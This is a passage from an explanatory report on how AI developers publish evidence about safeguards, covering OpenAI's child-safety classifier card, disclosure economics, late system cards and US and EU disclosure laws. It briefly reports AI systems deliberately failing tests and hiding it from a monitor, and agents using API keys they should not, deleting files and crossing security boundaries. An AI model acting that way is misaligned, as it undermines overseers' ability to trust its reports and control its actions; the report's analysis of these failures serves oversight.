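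Access to private material let METR catch a misleading public statement. According to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, METR compared the public and private versions of the August risk report, along with other data, and concluded that overall the public version understated how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Markus Brinsa gives the details in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026). The public version said the speedup had not yet reached a factor of 2. In the private version, the central estimate was just under 2, and Anthropic considered it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the private indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. The public wording was defensible given the central estimate, but it omitted how close that estimate was to 2 and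 how uncertain Anthropic was.

Reviewers could make heavy redactions easier to interpret by giving two conclusions, one based on the public evidence alone and one based on all the evidence. For example, an assessor of a biological safeguard might write that the public tests support a rating of "moderate" risk and that including the redacted tests lowers it to "low". This would show readers how much of the rating they were taking on trust without disclosing the redacted tests.

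McCandlish's reasons would justify much less secrecy about safeguards than about research methods. The danger may grow if a rival learns how to speed up its research. Anthropic may lose a commercial advantage if it reveals how it built a better classifier, but the rival's users will probably find it harder to cause harm.

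## What do other developers gain from published safeguards?

When a developer publishes how a safeguard works and how well it performs, other developers can copy the design, use the reported performance as a target, learn from its failures, or decide whether to buy or adopt the safeguard. To copy the design, they need a description of its parts and how the developer trained them. A target is useful only if the test behind it is clear, and buyers need to know how the safeguard will perform on their own traffic.

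### OpenAI's card for a child-safety classifier

In November 2026, OpenAI released a classifier that estimates whether an image is child sexual abuse material (CSAM). Platforms find known abuse images by hash matching, which compares an upload with fingerprints of images people have already verified. New images have no stored fingerprint, so platforms need a classifier to find them. OpenAI (2026) published a model card with the release. According to ROOST's *More Ways to Protect Children with Coop and a Milestone for Transparency* (2026), it is the first model card for any CSAM classifier. ROOST, which makes free safety software, has an interest in the release because it worked with OpenAI to build the classifier into its review tool, Coop.

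Few developers could have run the tests in OpenAI's model card, because possessing images of child sexual abuse is a crime in most countries. OpenAI had help from the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), which receives reports of such material in the United States. Rodriguez, Matias and colleagues (2026) explain in *OpenAI’s Model Card is a Great Step Forward for Child Safety* that this partnership let OpenAI train and test the classifier on restricted material from past cases. The results cover photographs and AI-generated images, with breakdowns by age, race and sex.

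The card details the trade-off between recall and precision (the share of flagged images that are abusive). The classifier gives each image a risk score, and a platform sets the trade-off by choosing the score at which it acts.

OpenAI also warns that precision in a test can differ greatly from precision in live use. Abuse images are much rarer among ordinary uploads than in the test, so false alarms make up a larger share of the flags, as in the earlier example of ten harmful conversations in ten million.

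OpenAI and three early partners therefore also tried the classifier on real material. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Releases Free CSAM Detection Tool and ChatGPT Warnings* (2026) reported these results:

| Tester | Result | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 48% fewer flags than its existing tool, for about the same number of abusive images | Precision, relative to the old tool |
| fal | Reviewers confirmed 72% of high-confidence flags as new CSAM | Precision at a strict setting |
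| invideo AI | One flagged case in four led to a ban | Enforcement |
| SafetyKit | The classifier detected 90% of cases involving drawings or animations | Recall on one kind of material |

OpenAI's result means reviewers have far fewer images to check. If the old tool flagged 1,000 images and 200 were abusive, the new one would flag about 520 to find the same 200, so precision would rise from 20% to 38%. But the comparison does not measure the classifier's recall, because it leaves out any abusive images that both tools missed.

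The partners' figures are hard to combine. The large apparent gap between fal's and invideo AI's results is hard to interpret because fal counted only high-confidence flags, while invideo AI's bans depend on its rules as well as on the image. SafetyKit's figure is encouraging, but the company had worked with OpenAI on an earlier safety classifier, so it is not a complete outsider.

### What a safety team can do with the figures

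The most important result is that the detection rate differed between racial groups. Rodriguez and colleagues report that the main detection signal caught about 61.3% of the abusive images tagged as Black, compared with 84.5% to 90.3% for the other groups. Its miss rate for images tagged as Black, about 38.7%, was 2.5 to 4 times the rate for the other groups.

A platform that adopts the classifier can estimate what this would mean for its own users. In an invented example, people upload 1,000 abusive images, 200 of which would be tagged as Black, and recall on the other 800 is 87%. The classifier would miss about 77 of the 200 and 104 of the 800. Images tagged as Black would make up 20% of the abusive images but 43% of the misses.

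The platform could lower its threshold and hire more reviewers to handle the extra false alarms. It could also add a second classifier trained on different material, which would help if the two miss different images. *Why AI 'Model Cards' Are an Urgent Necessity for Child Safety* (François, Mitchell and colleagues, 2026) recommends this kind of planning. It reports that organisations routinely give up on child-safety tools because they can't evaluate the tools' performance or work out how to integrate them.

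Developers that never use OpenAI's classifier can also learn from the gap by checking their own classifiers for it. To interpret the results, they need to know how many images were in each group. A recall of 61.3% would have a 95% interval of roughly 48% to 75% with 50 images, and 58% to 64% with 1,000. Even the wider interval ends well below 84.5%, so chance is unlikely to explain the gap unless the group was tiny. Ruling out chance would not identify the cause, because the images tagged as Black might, for example, include more of some other kind of image that the classifier often misses. Rodriguez and colleagues also point out that US racial categories do not measure physical appearance.

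OpenAI also says that the classifier performs less well on images of the youngest children, and that it has not tested the classifier on video. A company that runs a video generator could apply the classifier to single frames, but would have to test for itself how well that works.

### Why nobody can rank the classifiers

Rodriguez and colleagues explain that someone choosing between suppliers cannot tell whether 61.3% recall on this group is unusually bad, because the other developers of CSAM classifiers do not publish model cards. A competitor's recall on the same group could be 90% or 40%. Rodriguez and colleagues think similar biases probably exist elsewhere, given what researchers have found in text moderation and image filtering, but they have not measured them.

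Buyers have few other ways to compare products. François and colleagues count fewer than five commercial classifiers for new abuse material. The two that platforms mention most are Safer, from the child-protection nonprofit Thorn, and Google's Content Safety API. Buyers typically can't even find out whether a supplier trains its classifier on confirmed abuse images or combines a nudity detector with an age estimator. The second method avoids handling illegal material but can miss abuse where the child's face is hidden or the nudity is not explicit.

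OpenAI's improvement over its "existing tool" can't settle the matter either. OpenAI wrote in 2025 that it ran Thorn's classifier on uploads, but that classifier may not be the tool in the comparison, and another platform may not see the same difference.

Buyers couldn't rank suppliers fairly even if every supplier published a recall figure. One supplier might test on clear photographs of teenagers and another on AI-generated images of infants, and they might define abuse differently or choose different thresholds. A fair comparison requires testing every product on the same images, and either using the same false-positive rate or showing each product's full trade-off between recall and false positives. Since developers can't legally share these images, they would probably have to send their classifiers to an authorised body for testing. OpenAI calls for shared, independent benchmarks in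 its card, and ROOST has begun research on the accuracy of existing tools. In the meantime, Coop has a space for a model card beside every outside tool it offers, so buyers can see when a supplier has left it empty.

In 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI each ran their own safety tests on the other's public models, and they published the results that August. This gave both companies results from tests they had not designed. They relaxed some of the safeguards outside the models to avoid interference with the tests, so the results mainly show how the models behave and provide little evidence about how well the finished products are protected.

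### Which safeguards companies have adopted from each other

Similar safeguards are weak evidence of copying. OpenAI monitors conversations in two stages, and so does Anthropic, according to NeuralTrust. One company could have learned from the other, or each could have noticed independently that running a compute-heavy check on only a few conversations saves compute. In 2025, Anthropic published a classifier method in which a language model generates training examples from written rules about allowed and forbidden content. Showing that another company copied this method would require a statement from that company or a record of its development work.

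The clearest evidence of adoption is for components such as classifiers. OpenAI uses Thorn's classifier and matches uploads against Thorn's library of known images. Thorn's *Proactive Solution for CSE and CSAM Detection* lists Stability AI, which makes image generators, as a customer. Because the list comes from the supplier, it is reasonable evidence that Stability AI is a customer, but not that the product works well there. OpenAI's *Build with child safety in mind* directs other developers to the Thorn and Google classifiers.

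Adopting a component does not guarantee full coverage. In a letter to a US senator, OpenAI said it had implemented Take It Down, an NCMEC programme for removing intimate images of minors, and that it checks image uploads in all its products against the programme's hashes. Customers that meet strict requirements can be exempt from this check, so an outsider would need to know how many are exempt and what replaces the check to judge coverage.

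Other safeguards are free to download. In October 2025, OpenAI released two open-weight models that classify text using a policy the user writes, so a developer can change the rules without retraining the classifier. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-safeguard technical report* (2025) states that the models are subject to the Apache 2.0 licence and a usage policy. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s gpt-oss-safeguard enables developers to build safer AI*, OpenAI first built this approach for its own use and developed the released models with Discord, SafetyKit and ROOST.

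The published scores help developers choose between the models. They are F1 scores, which combine precision and recall into one number:

| Classifier | OpenAI's 2022 moderation test | ToxicChat |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-safeguard, larger | 82.9% | 79.3% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard, smaller | 82.9% | 79.9% |
| OpenAI's internal version | 82.8% | 81.3% |

The smaller model does at least as well as the larger one on these two tests, so a developer with similar material could reasonably start with the cheaper option. OpenAI warns that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good labelled examples can still do better, and that these models can be slow and expensive to run. A company with a large volume of messages and one well-defined problem may therefore be better off training its own classifier.

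### When another developer's fix carries over

OpenAI has also published a failure and a partial remedy for it. An earlier version of its 2024 moderation model was biased in what it labelled as hateful. OpenAI describes writing templates such as "[subject] is selfish" and filling in either a demographic group, to create an example of hate, or an object such as a "black blanket", to create a harmless example. Adding 69,000 synthetic examples raised an earlier version's average score on hateful content from 0.417 to 0.551, where 1 would be perfect.

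Another developer could try this quickly, since templates are easy to write. That developer would still have to run its own tests for bias, because the score measures overall accuracy on hateful content. OpenAI claims only that the examples reduced the bias to some degree.

The same remedy would be much harder to use for the gap in the CSAM classifier, because making synthetic training images would mean producing abuse material, which is a crime in many countries. Developers of these classifiers depend on organisations such as NCMEC for better data, so the published gap may be most useful to the people who collect and label the training images.

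### How a published result can hold safety back

Once a result is public, competitors may aim to match it and then stop. If a well-known developer reports 85% recall, another that reaches 86% can advertise a "leading" safeguard even if its own users need much more protection. The second developer can also reach 86% by flagging more images, which lowers precision.

Shared promises about practices can have the same weakness. In 2024, ten AI companies, including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, committed to child-safety principles in an effort led by Thorn and the nonprofit All Tech Is Human. The commitments include removing abuse material from training data and repeatedly stress-testing models (OpenAI, 2024). None sets a level of recall, so a company with a weak detector could keep them about as easily as one with a strong detector. The companies in the working group did agree to publish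 their progress every year, which gives critics a regular occasion to ask for results.

Another risk is that most platforms could come to rely on the same classifier. The images it misses would then get through on most platforms, and anyone who learned to evade it could do so nearly everywhere. This is a realistic concern because there are so few suppliers. A card that describes the classifier's weak points can help, because a platform can then choose a second classifier that is strong in those areas.

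### "Our competitor's safeguards are weaker"

A developer can also use a rival's weak safeguards to argue that its own model adds little risk. The reasoning is that if attackers can already get the same help elsewhere, stronger restrictions on one more model will inconvenience honest users and stop almost no attackers. This is called a marginal-risk argument because it is based only on the harm a release adds to what would have happened anyway.

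Since April 2025, OpenAI's safety framework has allowed the company to adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI says it would first confirm that the risk had changed, acknowledge the adjustment publicly, and check that the adjustment did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.

The reasoning is sound in some cases, because once an open-weight model is public, a second model with the same abilities may add very little risk. OpenAI compared its gpt-oss models with existing open-weight models before releasing them in 2025. It later applied its worst-case estimates for gpt-oss to the safeguard models built from them, because it had trained those models further without adding biological or cybersecurity data.

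For hosted models, the argument can seriously understate risk when several companies use it at once. Suppose two companies offer equally capable models with equally weak safeguards, and attackers using them carry out five successful attacks a year. If only one company strengthened its safeguards, the attackers would switch to the other model and the five attacks would still happen. Each company could truthfully claim that its own weak safeguards cause no additional attacks. But if both strengthened their safeguards, most of the attacks might fail. Regulators and outside reviewers should therefore ask what would happen if all the developers making the argument improved their safeguards together.

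To make this argument, a developer also needs evidence that attackers would switch to the rival's model, that the model is equally useful to them, and that its safeguards are as weak as the developer claims. Much of the evidence on safeguards comes from the rival's own disclosures, so candid developers are the easiest to cite. A developer that publishes nothing could point to OpenAI's 61.3% and claim to be no worse, and nobody could check the claim.

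### What companies share in private

Public system cards are a poor way to warn other companies about an ongoing attack. If a developer discovers a jailbreak that might also work on a competitor's model, publishing it would help attackers before the competitor could respond. Members of the Frontier Model Forum agreed in 2025 to share information about threats and vulnerabilities, and the Forum's guidance on biological evaluations allows trusted developers to see details that the public can't.

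Developers also share child-safety information through more specialised channels. OpenAI has begun participating in Lantern, a programme in which companies exchange signals about online child sexual exploitation. If one service bans a user for trying to produce abuse images and that user opens an account with a competitor, a shared signal might help the competitor recognise them, whereas a published recall figure would not. The Tech Coalition, the industry group that runs Lantern, also shares tools among its members. It says in *Initiate 2026*, an account of a hackathon, that it will support members as they move from testing these tools to using them. Business Standard's *OpenAI steps up child safety with new image classifier and ChatGPT warnings* reported that OpenAI had worked with Anthropic and Google to commission guidance on what an AI system should do when someone discloses abuse. The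 Coalition published the guidance for other developers.

Sharing safeguards with governments has different benefits from publishing them. Private tests by the British and American AI institutes helped Anthropic and OpenAI strengthen their own classifiers. Other developers benefit only if the institutes pass on a general lesson, such as a type of disguise that fools many classifiers, without exposing either company's system.

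Private sharing also leaves out people who are not members or partners. A small company that wants to add an image generator to its website can read OpenAI's card but may never see a confidential warning. Customers and researchers can't tell whether a warning led to a fix. Without describing any attacks, a developer could tell them how many private warnings it received in a year, how many applied to its own models, and how long the fixes took.

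## Why do some developers disclose little when disclosure is voluntary?

Outsiders who never see companies' private warnings depend on what each developer chooses to publish. A well-known argument in economics implies that developers will publish nearly everything, because buyers expect the worst of a seller who stays silent. *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman, 1981) showed that the argument holds even for a monopolist that will never deal with the same customers again and so has the most to gain from misleading them. *Good News and Bad News* (Milgrom, 1981) described a salesman who can withhold facts about his product but can't lie about them. If the buyer can tell when he is withholding something, the buyer assumes it is very unfavourable, so the salesman does best to disclose everything.

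Grossman gives the example of a seller whose boxes can each hold up to 100 apples. If he says that a box contains at least six, buyers should conclude that it contains exactly six, because if it held seven he would have said "at least seven" and charged more. By the same reasoning, if a developer says that a classifier blocks "more than 90%" of harmful requests, readers should assume that the true figure is barely above 90%.

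### How a cost of 20 points silences everyone below 40

Suppose developers' safeguards have quality scores spread evenly from 0 to 100. Each developer knows its own score, anyone can check a published score for free, and developers gain trust and customers in proportion to the score readers think they have. If nobody published, readers would assume each developer had the average score of 50, so every developer above 50 would gain by publishing. The silent ones would then average 25, so those above 25 would publish too, and so on until every developer with a score above 0 had published. Economists call this "unraveling".

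Now suppose each developer considers the drawbacks of publishing as bad as losing 20 points, for example because it takes staff time, delays a launch or helps competitors. A developer then publishes only if its score is more than 20 points above the score readers assume for developers that don't publish.

| Round | Free: assumed score of the silent | Free: who publishes | Cost of 20: assumed score of the silent | Cost of 20: who publishes |
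|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | Above 50 | 50 | Above 70 |
| 2 | 25 | Above 25 | 35 | Above 55 |
| 3 | 12.5 | Above 12.5 | 27.5 | Above 47.5 |
| End | 0 | Everyone above 0 | 20 | Above 40 |

A developer that scores 40 would have 20 points left after the cost of publishing. Silent developers score between 0 and 40 and also average 20, so it gains nothing by publishing. In this example, the cutoff is twice the cost as long as the cost is below 50. Readers are right to think less of silent developers, but they can't distinguish one that scores 5 from one that scores 39.

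Similar patterns occur in other markets. *Quality Disclosure and Certification*, a review by Dranove and Jin (2010), notes that highly ranked hospitals often advertise their rankings while average ones do not.

### Other reasons the argument fails for safeguards

The argument works only if readers can check what developers claim. Readers can't easily check a classifier's recall, because they need access to the system and a set of harmful requests. Vague claims are even harder to check. Grossman gives the example of a doctor who calls himself the best ulcer doctor in the world. Nobody can verify this, because "best" has no precise meaning, and "industry-leading safeguards" has the same problem. A developer with strong safeguards gains little by publishing a claim that a developer with weak safeguards could also make.

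Grossman suggests that a warranty can replace disclosure when quality is too costly to verify, because a seller who expects few breakdowns can afford to guarantee against them. An AI developer could similarly promise to compensate customers if hidden instructions in an email made its agent leak their data. But a warranty against an engineered epidemic would be almost worthless, because most victims would not be customers and no company could pay for the damage.

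Customers also may not reward better safeguards. One of Dranove and Jin's conditions for unraveling is that buyers will pay something for any improvement in quality. A classifier that blocks help with biological weapons mainly protects people other than the customer, and it can make the product worse for customers by interrupting harmless work. Much of the reward for publishing therefore has to come from governments, investors, insurers or the developer's own staff.

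Even readers who care may not draw the right conclusion from silence. Dranove and Jin suggest that patients may go on believing their own hospital is above average when it publishes nothing. Suppose that half of a developer's readers assume any silent developer is average, at 50, while the other half reason as Grossman expects. All developers below 33 would then stay silent, even if publishing were free. Developers also have less reason to publish a recall figure if few readers can interpret it, because even a good result would gain them little.

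A silent developer may also have nothing to disclose. Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, asked why managers withhold information even when releasing it would not affect the company's future earnings. One of his explanations is that investors don't know whether the manager has the information. Similarly, when a system card doesn't mention a red-team exercise, readers can't tell whether the developer skipped it or ran it and disliked the result.

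Suppose again that publishing is free, but only half of the developers have tested their safeguards and readers don't know which. The untested developers average 50, and readers can't tell them apart from tested developers who stay silent, so any tested developer below about 41 does better by staying silent. If 90% had run the test, the cutoff would fall to about 24. Tests can also be inconclusive. *Persuasion under Second-Order Uncertainty* gives an example in which a seller announces good results and withholds bad ones, so buyers can't distinguish bad results from inconclusive ones. Developers could make it harder for themselves to hide bad results by publishing a list of planned tests before they know the results.

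Dranove and Jin's review gives two further reasons for withholding information that could apply even to a developer with strong safeguards. If the developer publishes a good figure this year, readers will expect one next year, when the result may be worse. Disclosure can also reduce demand for a whole industry's products. Dranove and Jin use this to explain why cigarette makers were reluctant to disclose long-term harms even if some cigarettes were less harmful than others. Similarly, an AI company whose model resists jailbreaks better than any other might still prefer that customers not think about how often jailbreaks succeed.

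### Missing and late cards in 2025

Google launched Gemini 2.5 Pro in late March 2025 without a system card. Transformer's *Google breaks its promises* contrasted this with the practice of Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta, and noted that Google's announcement did not contain the word "safety".

Google had promised more. According to Nolan and Kahn (2025), in *Google’s latest AI model is missing a key safety report*, it had signed three relevant sets of commitments:

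- In July 2023, at the White House, it pledged to publish reports on all major public models more powerful than the current state of the art, including the results of safety evaluations and adversarial testing.
- In October 2023, it committed to a G7 code of conduct that calls for public reports on the capabilities and limitations of advanced systems.
- In May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, it promised public transparency about its risk assessments, except where publication would increase risk or reveal sensitive commercial information to a degree disproportionate to the benefit.

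On 2 April 2025, a spokesperson said that Google had tested Gemini 2.5 Pro before release and that documentation was "forthcoming". Google's *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025) followed on 16 April. According to the card, Google publishes one detailed technical report per model family, and the next would come after the 2.5 series was generally available. Gülen (2025), in *Experts say Gemini 2.5 safety report is too thin*, reported that Google publishes technical reports only for models it considers past the experimental stage and reserves some safety findings for a separate audit. Google told Fortune that any suggestion it had gone back on its commitments was "inaccurate". Kevin Bankston, of the Center for Democracy and Technology, called the six-page card "meager".

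A longer report appeared in late June, according to *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of 'breach of trust'* (Nolan, 2025). In August, 60 British lawmakers signed an open letter, published by the activist group PauseAI, that asked Google to define deployment as the point when the public can use a model. Google's explanation of the delay depends on the distinction between a preview and a finished product, but attackers can use either just as easily, so the letter's definition is the right one for misuse.

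The lawmakers also objected that Google had refused to confirm whether government bodies had tested the model. Google had not answered this question in April, but it said in its reply to the letter that the UK AI Security Institute was among the testers. This information was favourable and would have been easy to publish, so a reader who had assumed the worst from Google's silence would have been wrong.

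OpenAI gave a different reason for publishing no safety report on GPT-4.1 in 2025. It said the model was "not a frontier model", because OpenAI's reasoning models o3 and o4-mini did better on many benchmarks. This is a stronger explanation than Google's, since the White House pledge covered only models more powerful than the state of the art. But the explanation concerns only capability, and residual risk also depends on safeguards. OpenAI had also released its Deep Research tool weeks before publishing the tool's system card.

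xAI launched Grok 4 in July 2025 without a system card and published one in August. Meta published a card for Llama 4, but Nolan judged it about as brief as Google's. The brevity matters more for Llama 4 because it is an open-weight model.

In most of these cases, the company eventually published something. The economic argument treats disclosure as all or nothing, but a developer can also publish a short card, or publish one after most of the press coverage is over. Competition makes a short or late card more tempting. Sandra Wachter, of the Oxford Internet Institute, told Nolan and Kahn that companies were under more pressure than before to be first and fastest. In the worked example, if a developer can't delay a launch until the card is ready, the cost of publishing is higher, which raises the cutoff.

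### What Google and OpenAI did next

Both companies have since documented more of their models. Google DeepMind's *Model cards* page lists cards for Gemini 3 Pro, Gemini 3.1 Pro and several smaller models, such as Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite. It lists the Gemini 3 Pro card as last updated on 18 November 2025, the day Google launched the model, so the card must have existed by that day. This is an improvement on the three-week delay for Gemini 2.5 Pro. For other models, the update date can't establish a delay, because the card may have appeared earlier.

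OpenAI published a long card for GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. It also documented the smaller GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, although it could have declined to on the grounds it gave for GPT-4.1, that a stronger model was already available. But laws had begun to require some disclosure by then, so voluntary promises don't fully explain what OpenAI published. A card published on time can also omit the most useful facts, as Astra's card does by leaving out response times.

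### Why system cards may get worse as the stakes rise

The improvement may not last, because the incentive to mislead grows with the danger. An honest card does a developer little harm while its model's risk is low, but if the risk became high, an honest card might lead a government to stop the release or slow the company down, just when its leaders believed that falling behind a rival would be disastrous. Those leaders would then have reasons to reassure their own government to avoid restrictions, foreign governments to avoid conflict, the public to avoid unrest, and their employees to avoid protests.

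A developer's own employees may trust a reassuring system card and continue work they would have refused if they had known how weak the evidence was. This can happen without anyone lying, because people in a hurry can sincerely believe a poor argument for a conclusion they want. Outside criticism may therefore help a developer's staff as well as the public.

Even an honest developer's cards might decline, for these reasons:

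- **AI-written text.** Developers won't rely on AI systems that are obviously bad at writing system cards, and very good ones would do no harm. Quality may be lowest in between, when a system's drafts are just good enough for busy staff to accept.
- **Less time.** If models follow one another faster, developers may test an earlier version of a model and release a later one. Outsiders would also have less time to examine a card before the next model replaced it.
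- **More secrecy.** As research methods become more valuable, developers will guard them more closely, and more of a card's argument will depend on evidence that readers can't see. METR's heavily redacted November report on Anthropic is an early example.

Other factors could improve the cards. AI systems can repeat experiments, test which parts of a safeguard matter and read far more transcripts than people could. Anthropic's scan of old transcripts after its cybersecurity incidents would have been impossible by hand. Developers may also put more staff on documents that governments take seriously. Rivals, journalists and officials will have more reason to look for mistakes in those documents.

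These pressures mostly lead a developer to learn more about its model and write more carefully. They do less to make it publish a finding that could stop a release. Reviewers who see private evidence and can publish without permission could limit this problem, but so far Anthropic gives that freedom to few organisations. The forecast that cards will get worse is therefore plausible for the most dangerous models, although the record of Google and OpenAI since 2025 is evidence against it.

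Readers could track disclosure by checking each new card for the same items, which would show a decline more clearly than an overall impression.

### Damaging admissions that no law required

Some developers publish more than the economic argument about disclosure costs would predict. In March 2023, before any of the current disclosure laws, OpenAI conceded in its GPT-4 card that jailbreaks still worked. In 2026, it reported that a monitor had missed most of the cases in which Astra deliberately failed tests and hid it. Anthropic disclosed the eleven-month gap in its biological classifiers in a risk report under its voluntary policy, which it says reflects what it thinks best practice should be, even where this goes beyond the rules.

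Outside critics use what developers admit about their models as evidence against those models. Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* describes how AI systems working on difficult tasks sometimes use API keys they shouldn't, delete files or cross security boundaries to succeed. The writer had seen only a little of this personally and pointed to reports by others, "most centrally in Anthropic system cards".

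Developers may have several reasons to disclose flaws voluntarily. A company that advertises its caution may lose more from a concealed flaw that leaks than from one it announces. Some researchers may prefer to work where they can publish bad results, and readers who see a developer admit to one failure may find its other claims easier to believe. For such a company, these benefits offset some or all of the 20-point loss in the worked example.

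These cases show that developers sometimes disclose unflattering information that the law doesn't require. They can't show how much developers hold back, because outsiders can't count the findings a company decided not to publish.

### How criticism can reward silence

Developers that disclose more give critics more material. If a newspaper reports that one company's monitor missed 89% of a certain kind of misbehaviour, readers may conclude that its model is the most dangerous, even though rivals may never have run the test. If critics are harsher about a poor system card than about a missing one, they punish the more open companies and encourage the others to publish less.

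In the worked example, publishing lost a developer 20 points, and developers above 40 published. Suppose that critics, hoping for better cards, now attack every card that scores below 60, which loses its developer another 10 points. A developer at 50 would be left with 20 points if it published. If it stayed silent, it would join a group that ranges from 0 to 60 and averages 30, so it stops publishing, as does every other developer between 40 and 60.

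If critics also penalized silence by 10 points, the cutoff would return to 40. A developer at 40 would have 10 points left whether it published (40 − 20 − 10) or stayed silent (20 − 10). Critics could therefore continue to criticize weak cards without discouraging developers from publishing, provided that they criticized developers just as strongly for not publishing.

When a company discloses a problem, critics can ask its rivals whether they have had the same one. For example, Anthropic disclosed how often its training errors had exposed Mythos Preview's reasoning to the reward calculation. A critic who calls that figure alarming could also say which other developers have published a comparable figure, and ask the rest whether they have checked for such errors.

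*Ryan Greenblatt's Shortform* criticises the security Anthropic had applied to Claude Opus 4, but adds that, as far as he could tell, OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro were about as likely to need that level of protection and had "much worse mitigations". The comparison does not excuse Anthropic, but it gives readers reason not to treat the company with the most visible commitments as the only one with a problem.

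Critics can also be more lenient about a flaw that a developer admits than about one it denies. A developer that writes "we ran out of time to test the batch service" in its system card deserves criticism for the missing test, but it would deserve more if the card implied full coverage, because customers might then rely on a protection that isn't there.

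## What do laws require developers to publish about safeguards?

California, New York and Illinois have passed laws that make the largest AI developers publish information about catastrophic risk. The European Union does something similar through its AI Act and an attached voluntary code of practice. None of the four requires a developer to publish how well a classifier works.

The three American laws share most of their wording because New York and Illinois closely followed California's SB 53. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes them as a de facto national standard because they are so similar and developers release the same models in every state. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) instead describes an "emerging patchwork". For safeguards, "standard" is more accurate, because the required release reports are almost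 identical. The laws differ mainly in deadlines, fines and audits.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 | EU AI Act and code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027; safety framework and audit from 2028 | August 2025; enforceable since 2 August 2026 |
| Who has the main duties | Developers with revenue above $500 million that train a model with more than 10²⁶ operations | Same | Same | Providers of models with "systemic risk", presumed above 10²⁵ operations |
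| What the public gets | Safety framework; summary of risk assessments at release | Same, with the framework "in detail" | Same, plus a redacted audit report and a summary of it | Summaries of the framework and model report, where needed to assess or reduce risk |
| What only the regulator gets | Summaries of risk from internal use, usually quarterly; incident reports within 15 days | Same, but incident reports within 72 hours | Same as New York | Full framework and model report; serious incident reports |
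| What developers may redact | Trade secrets; details that affect cybersecurity, public safety or national security | Same | Same | Details that would weaken safeguards or reveal sensitive business information |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | Same as New York | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

Developers above the computing threshold but below $500 million in revenue also have to publish a basic report at release. But in California and New York, the civil penalties for failing to publish apply only to the large developers.

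### SB 53's report at release

California's SB 53, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), requires covered developers to publish a "transparency report" before or when they release a new or substantially modified model. All of them must list information such as supported languages, intended uses and general restrictions on use. Large developers must also summarize their catastrophic risk assessments, the results, the extent of outside evaluators' involvement, and other steps taken to follow their own framework. A system card that contains all the required information counts as the report.

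That list doesn't mention safeguards or residual risk by name. Developers could cover both under "results" and "other steps", and most of them probably will, but they can choose how much detail to give. The framework has to describe how the developer applies mitigations, reviews whether they are adequate and uses third parties to assess their effectiveness. A developer can describe that process without publishing any results.

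A developer that redacts a passage must describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as it safely can, and keep the original for five years. But this rule applies only to information that was in the document. If a developer never included its classifier's recall in the report, the rule doesn't require it to explain the omission.

Under SB 53, giving outsiders access to a model mainly so they can help develop or evaluate it does not count as deployment. In one of Anthropic's 2026 cases, biological classifiers were off for eleven months on human-feedback platforms, which may well fall under this exception. The gap was probably not a reportable "critical safety incident" either, because that term covers actual harm, or a model deceiving its developer in a way that increases catastrophic risk, and Anthropic found no clear misuse.

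The law requires a new report when a developer substantially modifies a model, but leaves developers to explain in their frameworks which modifications are substantial enough to count. When Anthropic narrowed Fable 5's biology classifier, it changed a separate system that screens the model's traffic. A developer could therefore weaken a classifier a great deal and reasonably conclude that it did not have to publish a new report.

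### When a reassuring sentence turns out to be false

SB 53 bans developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or how they manage it. The ban covers system cards, risk reports and presumably blog posts. It does not apply to statements that were made in good faith and were reasonable at the time.

Anthropic's February 2026 risk report listed manual vetting of users with classifier exemptions among its protections, although tens of thousands of contractors were exempt by accident. Nothing in Anthropic's account suggests bad faith, so a court would probably focus on whether it was reasonable to make the claim without first sending a test request through each access route. No statute settles this. A ruling that it was unreasonable would give developers a strong reason to run such tests, which take little effort.

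### What New York and Illinois add

The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* lets a new state office write rules. The office may consider further reporting or publication requirements if it decides they would help safety and transparency. It could require developers to report or publish recall and false-positive rates without new legislation, although a developer might challenge such a rule in court.

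The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* goes further on verification by requiring large developers to hire an independent auditor every year from 2028. Neither party may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee can't depend on the result. The auditor sees unredacted documents, though the developer can insist that the auditor read them on the developer's premises and take no notes. Within 30 days of receiving the audit report, the developer has to publish a redacted copy and a summary of the findings.

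Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) presents this as a move from transparency to verification. That is accurate, but the auditor verifies only compliance with the law, which mostly means checking whether the developer published what it had to and followed its own framework. If the framework promises "appropriate classifiers", an auditor can confirm that classifiers exist and that someone reviewed them, whereas a promise of at least 90% recall on a named test gives the auditor something to measure. Under the voluntary auditing proposals discussed earlier, auditors would examine a company's safety claims much more broadly.

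Illinois also calls for the release summaries to be machine-readable, to help people verify claims about models. This would make it easier to compare many reports, provided developers include comparable figures.

### The EU code's model report

The EU code has three chapters, and according to the European Commission, the one on safety and security is relevant only to the few providers of the most advanced models. Signing the code is optional. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains that developers may show in other ways that they comply with the act. The act is binding, but the documentation it requires goes mostly to regulators and to companies that build on a model, so the code is where the public might learn about safeguards.

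Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025), in *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, ask signatories to give the EU's AI Office a model report when they put a model on the market. Several of its required contents will be familiar from the earlier discussion of what a system card should include:

- why the developer considers the risk acceptable, with its safety margins
- the foreseeable conditions under which that reasoning would no longer hold
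- how the risk with safeguards compares with the risk from the model's full capabilities
- which safety mitigations the developer uses, and their limitations

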